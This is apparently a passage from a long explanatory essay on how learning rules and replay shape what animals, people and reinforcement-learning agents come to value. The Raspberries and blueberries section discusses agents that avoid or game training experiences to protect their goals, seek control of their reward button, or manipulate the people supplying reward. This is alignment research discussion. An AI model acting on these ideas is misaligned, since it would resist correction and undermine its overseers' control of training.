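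The article cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that the steering subsystem contains many specialised innate circuits. But these regions also control breathing and body temperature, which might require many cell types even if none of them trained the cortex. According to the article, the theory is "far from validated in its details", and testing it would probably require very large brain-mapping projects.

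A smaller experiment could test the claim that reward doesn't directly train low-level perception. Animals would see two unfamiliar images equally often and for the same length of time, but only one would precede juice. If early visual areas came to represent the rewarded image more precisely, this would count against Byrnes's view. The experimenter would have to check that the animals paid equal attention to both images, because attention could improve what a purely predictive system learns.

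## Does it matter whether learning follows each experience or a batch of them?

Two learners with the same rule for assigning credit can apply it at different times. An online learner updates after each experience, so each update can affect what it does next. A batched learner, such as one trained with PPO or GRPO, collects many episodes before it updates. A learner with replay stores its experiences and learns from them again later. These differences in timing could look like effects of the rule itself.

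### Two habits and a bag of tokens

In a hypothetical example, a child can reach for juice with either hand, and both always work. A bag holds one token for each hand. Each time, the child draws a token at random, uses that hand, gets the juice, then puts the token back and adds another of the same kind. If the first draw is left, two of the three tokens are now for the left hand, so the next draw is more likely to be left than right.

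After two draws, the child has used the left hand twice, once or never, each with a probability of one third. Every possible count remains equally likely however long the child continues, so the left hand's final share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. One child may end up using the left hand 90% of the time and another 20%, although the juice reward didn't depend on which hand they used.

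Another child draws 100 times before changing the bag, then adds a single token, split between the hands in proportion to the draws. If 56 of the 100 draws come up left, the left hand gains 0.56 of a token and the right hand 0.44, so the left hand's share rises only to 0.52. In the long run the share stays near one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

But this child also learns a hundredth as much from each draw, so we need to vary the timing and the step size separately.

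| When the bag changes | Tokens added per draw | Standard deviation of the final share |
|---|---|---|
| After every draw | 1 | 0.29 |
| After every draw | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| After every 100 draws | 1 | 0.063 |
| After every 100 draws | 0.01 | 0.031 |

A learner that updates after each experience is almost as stable as one that updates after a batch, provided it takes small steps. Chance has a large effect only if the learner changes a lot before it has had many experiences.

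Each new token also matters less as the bag fills up. If the steps stay the same size instead, a learner that adjusts its probabilities directly eventually settles on one hand, and batching only delays this. With a step of 0.1, the average chance that two choices in a row differ halves every 69 updates for a learner that updates after every choice, and every 6,900 updates for one that averages 100 choices per update. The drift stops if the learner compares the juice with what it expected, because once the learner fully expects the juice, getting it strengthens neither habit.

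### Learning again from old experience

Fast online learning makes learners differ at random, whereas replay can push them all in the same direction. On Monday, the child sees the red cup, hears the parent's voice and gets juice, and the weights for the cup and the voice each rise to 1/2. On Tuesday, the child sees the cup without hearing the voice and gets juice again, so the cup's weight rises to 1. The voice's weight stays at 1/2, because an ordinary update changes only the weights of things that were present.

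If the child now replays Monday, the two weights add up to a prediction of 1.5, but the juice was only 1. Sharing the error of –0.5 equally lowers the cup's weight to 3/4 and the voice's to 1/4. Replaying Tuesday returns the cup's weight to 1. Each further round halves the voice's weight, which tends towards 0. A learner that trained repeatedly on a batch containing both days would reach the same result. Without replay, the child stays fond of the voice on its own, despite the same experiences and learning rule.

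This works only because Tuesday separated the cup from the voice.

Artificial agents such as DQN store the state, action, reward and next state from each step in a memory. At each update they learn from a random sample of these steps, many of which come from older versions of the policy. Q-learning can use old steps because it estimates the reward that the best later actions would bring, whichever policy chose the original action. An ordinary policy gradient needs actions from the current policy, or a correction for using actions from a different one, so PPO and GRPO mostly learn from fresh batches.

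With prioritised replay, an agent replays the memories with the largest prediction errors more often. The child would replay Monday first, because Tuesday's prediction is already correct. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (Roscow, Howe and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which agents with this priority learned Atari games faster and more successfully than agents without it.

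Prioritised replay can also create a bias. If a cue brings a reward of 1 on 10% of occasions, a learner that replays every memory equally often will value the cue at 0.1. A learner that replays each memory in proportion to its error will replay the rare rewarded occasions too often, and its value for the cue will settle at 0.25. If approaching the cue carries a penalty of 0.2, this learner will keep approaching it even though the penalty exceeds the average reward. A programmer can prevent this by making smaller changes for memories that the learner replays more often. Without this correction, prioritised replay would favour large but rare rewards.

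### Replay in the brain

Each place cell in the hippocampus fires when an animal is in a particular place. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, describe how these cells replay past routes while the animal rests, and sometimes during a task. Many of these replays accompany sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of electrical activity in the hippocampus. Lansink, Goltstein and colleagues (2009), in *Hippocampus Leads Ventral Striatum in Replay of Place-Reward Information*, found that during sleep the hippocampus reactivates information about a place shortly before the ventral striatum reactivates information about the reward there, which is the right order for linking the place to the reward.

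*Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells* (2015) describes an experiment that created such a link artificially. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How to insert a memory into the brain of a sleeping mouse*, the researchers recorded from five mice as they explored a chamber and found cells that fired when the mice were in a certain spot. During a one-hour nap, electrodes stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, which is rewarding, whenever those cells became active. Afterwards the mice headed for that spot.

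The mice had received the reward while asleep somewhere else, so credit went to the place their brain activity represented rather than the place where they were. The stimulation was artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary sleep creates preferences this way.

### Which experiences return

If replay can build dispositions, it matters which experiences the brain replays. Rewarded experiences are often surprising too, so Roscow and colleagues designed a maze to separate reward from surprise. Its three arms gave sugar water on 75%, 50% and 25% of visits, as long as the rat hadn't just come from the same arm. A reward in the 25% arm is worth no more than one in the 75% arm, but it is much more surprising. After 15 daily sessions, the team changed the probabilities for the best and worst arms to 87.5% and 12.5%, then swapped those two probabilities for the last two sessions.

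The team fitted a Q-learning model to the choices of six rats and then added simulated replay between sessions. Neither random replay nor replay that favoured reward significantly improved the model's predictions. Replaying the choice with the largest recent prediction error did, even with only one replayed trial per night. This advantage disappeared when the team shuffled the order of the trials, so it depended on how the rats had learned over time.

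Recordings from three other rats were more mixed. Some pairs of striatal cells that reactivated together during rest had responded most to less expected rewards, which fits replay of prediction errors. But the reactivated pairs linking the hippocampus and the striatum had been most active as the rat approached an arm where it expected a reward. The behavioural evidence is also indirect, because the team inferred the effect of replay from how well a model fitted and didn't alter replay itself.

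In the model without replay, the fitted learning rates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.03, so a single trial corrected at most about 3% of an error. With rates this low, updating after each trial or after a batch would give similar results in the token example.

Other experiments found different priorities for replay. *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay* (Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor, 2023) found that when rats ran on two tracks, sleep replay of a track increased with the number of laps but decreased as the track became familiar. *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning* (Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki, 2020) found that rats preferentially replayed places connected with reward. During learning, they also replayed an efficient path they had never taken, so replay can include behaviour that no reward has yet strengthened.

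People seem to use replay partly to keep old memories from fading. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that replay after feedback favoured paths that people had visited less in the recent past. *Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information* similarly found that replay favoured things people hadn't learned well.

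Each of these priorities could affect values differently. Replaying frequent experiences would strengthen already common habits, somewhat like adding tokens to the bag. Replaying neglected ones could preserve an old liking that the animal now rarely acts on. Replaying surprises would correct mistaken predictions, as it did for the parent's voice.

*Exploring replay* explains an influential theory by Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw, in which the value of replaying an experience is its "gain" multiplied by its "need". Gain is how much the replay would improve the animal's choice in that situation, and need is how often the animal can expect to be in that situation. If replay would improve a choice by 0.5 and the animal expects to face it four times, the replay is worth 2. If replay wouldn't change the choice, it is worth nothing. A child who already reaches for the juice every time has nothing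 to gain from working out whether the cup or the voice deserved the credit, so this kind of replay would not resolve the ambiguity.

*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* proposes that replay follows the ordinary principles of memory and that any benefit to later choices is a side effect. It disputes that the brain chooses replays to improve behaviour, citing tasks in which animals' replay didn't match the options they preferred.

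Replay may also spread the influence of reward to neutral objects nearby. *Retroactive and graded prioritization of memory by reward* reports that people who explored a maze remembered neutral objects better the closer those objects had been to the reward. The effect appeared only after 24 hours, was stronger after longer rest, and held up in six data sets. Remembering an object better doesn't mean valuing it more, but a correlate of reward that stays in memory has more chances to receive credit later.

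### One event, many updates

The hippocampus can also learn from a single event. In 2017, Bittner and colleagues described how a cell in a mouse's hippocampus can become a place cell for a new spot almost immediately. A long-lasting electrical signal in the cell's branches strengthens inputs that were active within several seconds before or after it, even if those inputs hadn't made the cell fire. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* suggests that this kind of plasticity might strengthen connections between cells that represent places near a reward, and so bias later replays towards those places.

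Fast storage and replay together can turn one chance event into a strong preference. At a learning rate of 0.01, a single reward moves an estimate 1% of the way towards the new result. Replaying the event 100 times moves it about 63% of the way. Small steps protected the child with the tokens from early luck, but this protection fails if the same lucky event is replayed many times.

Brains learn both from experiences as they happen and from stored ones later. Dopamine can change a synapse within seconds of an action, and the hippocampus keeps a record from which other areas can learn hours later, in a different order and with some events repeated. Large networks learn from batches, but a long reinforcement learning run consists of many updates, and each one changes the behaviour that produces the next batch.

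### Raspberries and blueberries

An agent that understands how it learns could also choose its experiences to control how it changes. In the discussion under *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner imagines an agent that has received a reward of 1 for each raspberry and has come to want raspberries. It faces a maze containing a blueberry that would bring a reward of 100. The agent foresees that getting the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and so collect fewer raspberries in future. So it stays out of the maze and is never trained on the experience that would have changed it.

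The agent has to be very careful, though. Suppose a policy gradient has a learning rate of 0.01 and a baseline that stays at 1, and the odds of entering start at 1 to 1,000. Each visit nearly triples the odds at first, and after eight visits the agent enters more often than not.

One commenter objected that an agent that could predict how the blueberry would affect its goals could also predict the reward of 100, and that any sensible planner would go and get it. The commenter offered to bet that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model of its environment, would do so. Another replied that such an agent judges plans by what it has learned to value, which may differ from the reward. The first answered that EfficientZero's training would feed the predicted reward back into those learned values. They disagreed about whether predicting a reward can change an agent's values before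 it receives any, which an experiment could test.

A separate exchange in the same discussion was about the timing of updates. Byrnes had argued that an agent might protect its goals by avoiding experiences that would change them. A commenter noticed that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on trained systems that develop goals of their own, seems to predict the opposite. On that account, an agent that wants raspberries would protect that goal by deliberately collecting blueberries during training.

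Byrnes replied that the two predictions are based on different kinds of learning. He was describing an agent with a model of the world that learns online, as a person does during a lifetime. The paper mostly describes updates at the end of each episode, which he compared to evolution. Someone who wants to keep their taste for raspberries should avoid a drug that would replace it, but to spread the taste through evolution, they should have many descendants who inherit it.

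For example, two policies might both want raspberries, but one refuses the blueberry and scores 1, while the other collects it and scores 100. If a trainer copies each policy in proportion to its score, the second makes up about 99% of the next generation, and its copies still want raspberries. According to another commenter, selection among whole policies favours getting as much reward as possible. If training instead strengthens particular parts of a policy, an agent protects its values by earning reward only for things it already values, even if it earns less overall.

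| | Avoids blueberries to protect its goal | Collects blueberries to protect its goal |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent wants | Raspberries in future, beyond the present episode | Raspberries in future, beyond the present episode |
| What it must know | That this reward would make it want blueberries | That its score determines whether its policy survives |
| What it must control | Whether it comes across blueberries | Whether it collects blueberries now and returns to raspberries later |
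| How training must work | Reward changes the parts of the policy that led to it | The trainer keeps or discards whole policies |

The last row matters more than whether the updates are online or batched. PPO and GRPO update after a batch, but they change individual weights rather than copying the winning policy. If an agent trained this way collects blueberries, the update strengthens whatever made it do so. That could be a direct liking for blueberries, or the thought that collecting them will protect its taste for raspberries. If that thought caused the action, even an online policy gradient would strengthen it. This is Demski's distinction between local and global credit.

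The same commenter suggested a self-described "hare-brained" test. Training would mix both kinds of update and clearly label which kind each episode was for. If an agent consistently earned more reward when whole policies were at stake, it would probably be reasoning about its own training.

Turner has suggested another way to resist change when you can't avoid the reward. If a villain stimulates your reward circuits, you could imagine as vividly as possible that you are saving a puppy, so that the reward strengthens your altruism instead. He admits people probably can't do this. It might work under a learning rule that credits whatever is active at the time, but not under a policy gradient.

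An agent might also try to influence the reward itself. Pope remarks in a note to Turner's essay that an AI would probably want control of its reward button just to prevent changes to its values. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes how an agent that learns its reward function from a person while trying to maximise it can gain by manipulating that person, whose feedback determines what counts as reward. The agent can't affect that feedback if the trainers finish learning the reward function before the agent starts to act.

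### Language models that keep learning in use

An agent has the most influence over its own training if it keeps learning while it works. Most language models don't, and *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) notes that most AI systems stay the same after deployment even though the world keeps changing. But *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found 87 papers on updating a model's weights during use and describes this research as growing fast. Some of the methods give the model a periodic "sleep" phase, which moves what it has learned from recent context into its long-term weights. This is similar to how the brain stores experiences quickly and replays them later.

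Much of this learning doesn't involve reward. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) trains one set of weights in each block of the network to help predict the next token, updating them as the model reads successive chunks of text. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains a model on 20 facts one at a time and tests whether it can still use the earlier ones after each update. Forgetting is the usual problem with online updates, and a common remedy is to keep a store of old examples. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) updates a rehearsal memory as new data arrive, and reports that its method beat its competitors on average across five text classification datasets.

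Some systems do learn from reward while in use. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), another survey, describes TTRL, in which a model answers the same question several times, treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the answers that match it. If 55% of the answers agree, those become more common next time, whether or not they are right. Each hand's share in the bag of tokens stayed the same on average, but in TTRL an early majority tends to grow, so even large batches could entrench a habit that no outside reward had favoured.

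Developers also have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of its certification, rather than the computing time, because the benchmark reports and safety reviews all refer to one exact set of weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from feedback while their weights stay frozen, so anything they learn has to be stored outside the network. If it is stored as text, people can read it and delete it, which is much harder with a disposition spread across billions of weights.

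## Do animals and people who credit rewards differently come to value different things?

Experimenters give animals or people the same rewards and look for individuals who credit them differently, or they disturb a part of the brain that assigns credit. They can then check whether those individuals pursue different things. They use these indirect methods because nobody can infer a rat's dispositions from its synapses, or replace its learning rule without changing anything else.

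### A lever that some rats come to want

Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, slid a lit lever into a rat's chamber for eight seconds, then withdrew it and dropped a food pellet into a tray beside it. The pellet came whatever the rat did. With training, some rats, called sign-trackers, ran to the lever as soon as it appeared. Others, called goal-trackers, went straight to the tray and waited.

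The experiment used ten rats from each of two lines, one bred to react strongly to new surroundings and the other to react weakly. The strongly reacting line became sign-trackers and the other became goal-trackers. Both lines learned at about the same speed, so the lever predicted food equally well for both. Rats that saw the lever and got the food at unrelated times learned neither habit.

The day after the last of 12 sessions, the team tested whether the rats wanted the lever itself. Poking the nose into one hole brought the lever back for two seconds, but never any food. Both lines poked that hole more than a second hole that did nothing. This preference was stronger in the sign-trackers, though the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Flagel and colleagues had found a similar difference in ordinary laboratory rats.

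This is fairly good evidence of a value, because the rats learned a new action to get something that no longer came with food. A habit of running to the lever wouldn't explain the poking. But the test lasted only 40 minutes. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* cites one study in which sign-trackers were slower to give up when the food stopped, and three in which they were less affected when the food lost its appeal. It adds that a later study contests this.

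The lever's pull also depends on the food. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* describes it as the cue's learned value multiplied by the animal's current drive. If the lever's learned value is 0.8 and the rat's hunger is 0.5, the pull is 0.4, and if the rat isn't hungry, the pull is 0.

### What dopamine does in the two kinds of rat

On the standard account, the dopamine burst should move from the food to the lever in any rat that has learned what the lever predicts. Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, in five rats from each line. The burst moved as expected in the sign-trackers, but in the goal-trackers the food kept producing as much dopamine as before. Six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers among ordinary rats showed the same two patterns.

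The team also gave rats flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, before each of the first seven sessions. The drug suppressed both kinds of approach while it was active, so the team tested what the rats had learned in an eighth session without it. Rats from the goal-tracking line then went to the tray as readily as rats that had never received the drug, so they had been learning while drugged. Rats from the sign-tracking line still didn't approach the lever, and they hadn't started approaching the tray instead.

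Flagel and colleagues conclude that rats need dopamine to learn to want a cue, but not to learn what the cue predicts. The second half of that conclusion may be too strong. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* reports that goal-tracking also depended on one type of dopamine receptor, D1, while only the acquisition of sign-tracking depended on a second type, D2. In support of Flagel and colleagues, the review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* cites work in which silencing dopamine neurons while the cue was present impaired sign-tracking and spared goal-tracking. So dopamine seems to matter more for wanting the lever, but it isn't irrelevant to goal-tracking.

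It's harder to say whether the two kinds of rat have different learning rules. The sign-tracking line also had poorer impulse control, and it released more dopamine in response to reward even before training. These differences can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary rats with similar activity levels and similar dopamine responses to food still divide into the two kinds. But a rat that runs to the lever also gets more experience of it, so the two groups' experiences increasingly differ even though they receive the same pellets.

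Whether a rat sign-tracks or goal-tracks also depends on the cue. In *Toward isolating the role of dopamine in the acquisition of incentive salience*, Chow, Nickell and colleagues used levers and tones that predicted reward equally well, but the levers produced sign-tracking and the tones produced goal-tracking. A difference in learning rule between individuals can't explain that result, although a tone gives a rat little to approach.

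### Two learning systems in one rat

*Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues, 2014) explains the rats' behaviour with two learning systems that run side by side. One is a planner that learns what follows each action and works out that going straight to the tray is best. It doesn't use prediction errors of the kind dopamine is thought to carry. The other learns a value for each object from prediction errors, and when the rat heads for an object, only that object's value changes.

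A weighted sum of the two determines how attractive each action is:

$$P(s,a) = (1-\omega)\,A(s,a) + \omega\,V(f)$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the planner's estimate of the action's value minus its estimate for the best action, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest. $V(f)$ is the learned value of the object $f$ that the action is directed at, and $\omega$ is the weight on object values.

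The lever gains a higher value than the tray because it is present only just before food. The tray is always there, and a rat that checks it between trials finds it empty, which lowers its value.

Suppose the lever's value is 0.9 and the tray's is 0.5. The planner assigns a value of –0.2 to going to the lever, because going there first makes the rat reach the pellet later.

| Weight on object values | Go to the lever | Go to the tray | More attractive |
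|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | Tray |
| 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | Equal |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.40 | Lever |

The same numbers also explain the dopamine responses. In a goal-tracker, the tray predicts only 0.5 when a pellet worth 1 arrives, so the food produces a prediction error of 0.5. Checking the empty tray then lowers its value again, so the error never goes away. In a sign-tracker, the lever already predicts nearly all of the reward, so the food produces little error.

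Lesaint and colleagues also tried combining the planner with an ordinary learner that values whole situations instead of objects. This failed to produce both kinds of rat because the two systems converge to the same values, as the Q-learning theorem implies. Both prefer the tray, so changing the weight between them has no effect. Three other combinations did produce both kinds of rat. Two of them added a bonus for approaching the lever, or for approaching either object. But unlike the combination of planner and object values, none of the three matched both the dopamine recordings and the drug results.

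In this model every rat has the same two learning systems, and the rats differ mainly in which system has more control over behaviour. Lesaint and colleagues fitted the other settings separately for each group, but only to match the data more closely. If the model is right, individuals can come to want different things without differing in how either system learns. This is possible only because the two systems in each brain assign credit differently.

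The model wrongly predicts more goal-tracking when a drug in the nucleus accumbens suppresses sign-tracking, and it can't explain why such a drug reduces approach to the lever on the first trial. It also makes the testable prediction that shorter gaps between trials, which leave less time to check the tray, should shrink the goal-trackers' response to food and produce more goal-tracking overall. Lesaint and colleagues cite earlier work in which shorter gaps reduced sign-tracking.

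### Monkeys that credit the wrong picture

Brain damage allows a more direct test, because an experimenter can compare the same animal before and after the damage. Walton, Behrens and colleagues (2010), in *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain*, trained six macaques to choose among three pictures on a touchscreen. Each picture had its own chance of bringing a reward, and the best picture changed halfway through a 300-trial session. The team then removed the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, from three of the monkeys.

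These three still found the best picture at the start of a session about as fast as the others, and they still noticed when it began to yield less reward. But when the best picture changed, they failed to find the new one and stick with it. They now switched pictures more often than before, so they weren't clinging to the old choice.

Walton and colleagues found the reason in the monkeys' choices over the previous few trials. When a monkey with brain damage had chosen picture A many times, then tried B and got a reward, the reward made it more likely to go back to A. A simple credit trace could produce this effect. Suppose the monkey chose A on four trials and B on the fifth, and credit falls by 30% with each step back. B gets a credit of 1, while the four choices of A get a total of $0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24 = 1.77$.

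Credit also spread forwards, so an earlier reward for A made the damaged monkeys more likely to stay with B. In neither case did they become more likely to choose the third picture, so they weren't just choosing at random.

All six monkeys had shown a weaker version of this spread before the surgery, much as dopamine at first strengthened neighbouring movements in Tang and colleagues' mice. The damage seems to have removed a precise way of assigning credit and exposed a cruder one. *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution* reports that healthy people also use both at once, but rely mostly on the precise one.

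The statistics are fragile because they come from only three monkeys with brain damage. Later work has placed the critical area further to the side than the areas Walton and colleagues concentrated on, according to *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*. Disrupting this region with ultrasound has a similar effect to removing it. Monkeys then repeat choices they made while rewards were generally plentiful, even if those choices earned nothing.

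Of these animal experiments, this one comes closest to changing how credit is assigned without changing the response to reward. But it provides little evidence about lasting values, because the pictures were new in every session and no preference had to last more than 300 trials. When the best picture stayed the same throughout a session, the monkeys with brain damage learned more slowly than the others only if rewards were scarce. By the second half of those sessions, they were choosing about as well. Less precise credit assignment had delayed their learning without leaving them with a different preference, which fits the view that reward ultimately determines which values are learned.

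### People who spread credit

*Prefrontal cortex state representations shape human credit assignment* (Lamba, Nassar and FeldmanHall, 2023) measured the same kind of spread in people. In a brain scanner, 28 adults played an investment game with four partners and a matching game with four coloured slot machines. On each trial they could invest up to $10. The game quadrupled the investment, and the partner or machine returned up to half of the total. One partner always returned more than the player invested, another always returned less, and the machines followed the same schedule.

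Players learned better about people than about machines. On average they invested $7.12 with the generous partner and $1.71 with the mean partner, compared with $6.43 with the generous machine and $2.71 with the mean machine.

To explain this, the team fitted a learning model in which a number $c$ represents the precision of credit. After each outcome, the partner or machine responsible receives a share $c$ of the update, and the other three divide the rest. On average, $c$ was 0.74 for partners and 0.54 for machines. If a good outcome produces an update of 1, the generous partner gains 0.74 and each other partner about 0.09. For machines, the corresponding gains are 0.54 and about 0.15. Credit also spread more widely after losses than after gains, so a loss on one machine made players warier of the rest.

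People who assigned credit more precisely had more distinct patterns of activity for each partner or machine in the prefrontal cortex, including the orbitofrontal part. This held after the team adjusted for differences in learning rate, and the brain's response to prediction errors was about as strong in both games. So the difference may lie in what the brain represents, while the learning rule stays the same. A rule can credit four partners separately if each produces a distinct pattern. If the patterns overlap, some of the credit will go to the wrong partner, as it does for the child whose cortex combines the cup and the parent's voice.

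The evidence is a correlation, so it can't show that sharper patterns cause sharper credit. Faces are also more complex than coloured machines, although Lamba and colleagues found faster learning about people in an earlier study that matched the two for complexity. More importantly for the question of values, the investments show how much money players expected back, and a player might trust a generous partner without coming to care about them. One could test this by ending the payments and letting players choose whom to meet.

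### Blocking, and fifteen failures to find it

What an animal learned earlier can also keep a cue from getting credit. In the original blocking experiment, which Leon Kamin reported in the 1960s, rats pressed a bar for food. *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022) describes the procedure. One group first had 16 trials in which a noise preceded a shock. Both groups then had eight trials in which the noise and a light together preceded the shock. Finally, the light came on alone.

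Frightened rats stop pressing, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the presses during the light by the total during the light and just before it. A score of 0.5 means no fear. Rats without the earlier noise training scored about 0.05, or one press during the light for every 19 before it. Rats with that training scored 0.45. Both groups had the same eight pairings of light and shock, but the rats with the earlier training showed almost no fear of the light.

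Kamin also found overshadowing, in which a strong cue takes credit from a weak one without any earlier training. Rats learned to fear a quiet noise when it alone preceded shocks, but hardly learned to fear it when a light accompanied it. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) note that overshadowing can fade with extended training. In the earlier calculation with a bright light and a faint sound, gradient descent's unequal division of credit persisted however many identical trials followed, so rats whose overshadowing fades can't be learning in quite that way.

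For decades, psychologists treated blocking as a basic fact that any theory of learning had to explain. Then Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, reported 15 experiments on mice and rats, none of which produced a significant blocking effect. They copied or closely followed published procedures, and their last experiment repeated an earlier one exactly with 60 rats. Their combined data were about eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was.

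Their control animals also had earlier training, but with a different cue. This is a stricter comparison than Kamin's because it rules out the possibility that the earlier shocks alone made the difference. Any published results that came from weaker controls may not have been true blocking.

Soto (2017) replied that contemporary learning theory can explain many of the failures. In ten of the experiments, all the cues were sounds, so animals may have transferred what they knew about one sound to another. In three others, even the control animals barely responded to the test cue, so there was almost no responding for blocking to reduce. Seraganian adds that averaging over as many as ten test trials without shock or food would shrink any difference, whereas Kamin looked only at the first trial. Maes and colleagues defended their conclusions against Soto in *Failures to replicate blocking are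 surprising and informative*. They had already repeated the analysis without the experiments in which the animals responded very little or very strongly, and the result still favoured no blocking.

That analysis doesn't refute Soto's point about sounds, because five of its six experiments used only sounds. Excluding every experiment that Soto criticised leaves two, with 21 and 20 mice. In one, both groups were extremely afraid of the test cue, which is hard to reconcile with blocking. In the other, the difference was in the direction that blocking predicts but wasn't significant. Two small experiments can't overturn an effect that researchers have reported in rats, rabbits, honeybees and people, but the full set of failures shows that nobody can yet reliably predict when blocking will occur.

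The blocking effect can be small in people. *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* found blocking in 200 people who judged which cues led to an allergic reaction, but the difference was only 0.15 of a standard deviation. *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* found weaker blocking in people with high paranoia, who were more inclined to blame the redundant cue. They also learned less about the control cue, so they may not have a specific problem with dividing blame between cues. Both studies measured judgements about causes, not what people came to want or avoid for its own sake.

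When blocking occurs, it shows that a cue doesn't receive credit just because it accompanies a reward or a penalty. It doesn't show that animals with different learning rules acquire different values, since both groups presumably learn by the same rule and differ only in their histories. Kamin also tested the rats on a single trial soon after training, so the results don't show whether the fear, or its absence, would have lasted.

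### Tastes, lights and illness

In 1966, the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a tube that set off a flash and a click at every lick, so the taste, light and noise always came together. They then made some rats ill with radiation or a drug, and gave others an electric shock. Afterwards, they separated the taste from the light and noise.

| Penalty during training | Flavoured water, no light or noise | Plain water with light and noise |
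|---|---|---|
| Illness | Rats avoided it | Rats drank it |
| Shock | Rats drank it | Rats avoided it |

The rats must have been readier to connect some cues with some outcomes before the experiment began. A difference in how noticeable the cues were can't explain the result, because if the taste was the stronger cue, it should have received most of the credit under both penalties. Blocking can't explain it either, since neither cue had been trained first.

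That readiness could come from the wiring if, as Byrnes suggests, sights and sounds don't reach the circuit that predicts nausea. An artificial network wired in the same way would make the same choices even if it were trained with backpropagation. So the experiment is strong evidence that two learners given the same cues and the same penalty could come to avoid different things, but the cause is more likely the wiring than the learning rule.

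Rats can learn to avoid a taste even when the illness begins an hour or more later, whereas traces in slices of striatum lasted only a few seconds. Learning over such a long delay does seem to need a special mechanism. Either the brain marks tastes in a way that lasts much longer, or it recalls the taste when the illness starts.

Taste aversions can also last long after the experience that caused them. People who catch a stomach bug after a meal often come to dislike the food, and may keep avoiding it even though they know the food didn't make them ill.

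## Do artificial agents trained by different algorithms on the same reward acquire different goals?

A programmer can train two artificial agents on the same reward with different algorithms and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with a rat. In cliff walking, a small task from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 2018 textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, changing only the algorithm makes the agents behave differently.

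### Two paths past the same cliff

The world is a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares in between are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of –1, except that stepping onto the cliff gives –100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge and down to the goal, which takes 13 steps and gives a return of –13.

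Q-learning learns this route. A similar algorithm called SARSA learns to walk one or two rows further from the edge, which takes 15 or 17 steps. Both algorithms keep a table of action values. Both usually choose the best action in the table, but choose at random 10% of the time. They differ only in the target towards which they move each entry:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad \text{SARSA: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

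Q-learning assumes the agent will choose the best action next, whereas SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes, even if it is random.

Suppose rewards are not discounted and the agent steps onto an edge square ten steps from the goal. From there, going forward is worth –10, going up or back is worth –12, and stepping off the cliff is worth –113, which is the penalty plus the 13 steps from the start. Q-learning's target is $-1 - 10 = -11$. SARSA's target depends on the agent's next move, which is forward 92.5% of the time and in each of the other three directions 2.5% of the time, so it averages –13.7. *Temporal Difference Learning*, an online tutorial, explains that this lowers SARSA's values near the cliff, which steers the agent away from it.

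SARSA's caution earns more reward while the agents are still exploring. About a quarter of attempts to walk along the edge end in a fall, so that route has an average return of between –45 and –50, compared with about –21 for a path one row further up. Without random actions, the edge route is better, with a return of –13 against –15.

According to the tutorial, the two algorithms find the same policy when there is no exploration. If a programmer gradually reduces exploration, SARSA's path moves back to the edge. But if the programmer trains both agents with 10% exploration, then switches off exploration and learning together, the SARSA agent keeps taking the longer route even though it no longer risks a random fall.

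This is a lasting disposition that depends on the algorithm, but it is a weak example of a value. Q-learning estimates the return from the best possible behaviour, while SARSA estimates the return from the agent's actual behaviour, including its mistakes, so the two algorithms have different objectives even though the rewards are the same. The task also doesn't separate any correlates of reward, so it can't show what either agent is pursuing.

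### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) did separate the correlates. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that just gets stuck has lost its competence, which is a different kind of failure.

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin brings a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The team trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places and tested the agents without further training. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

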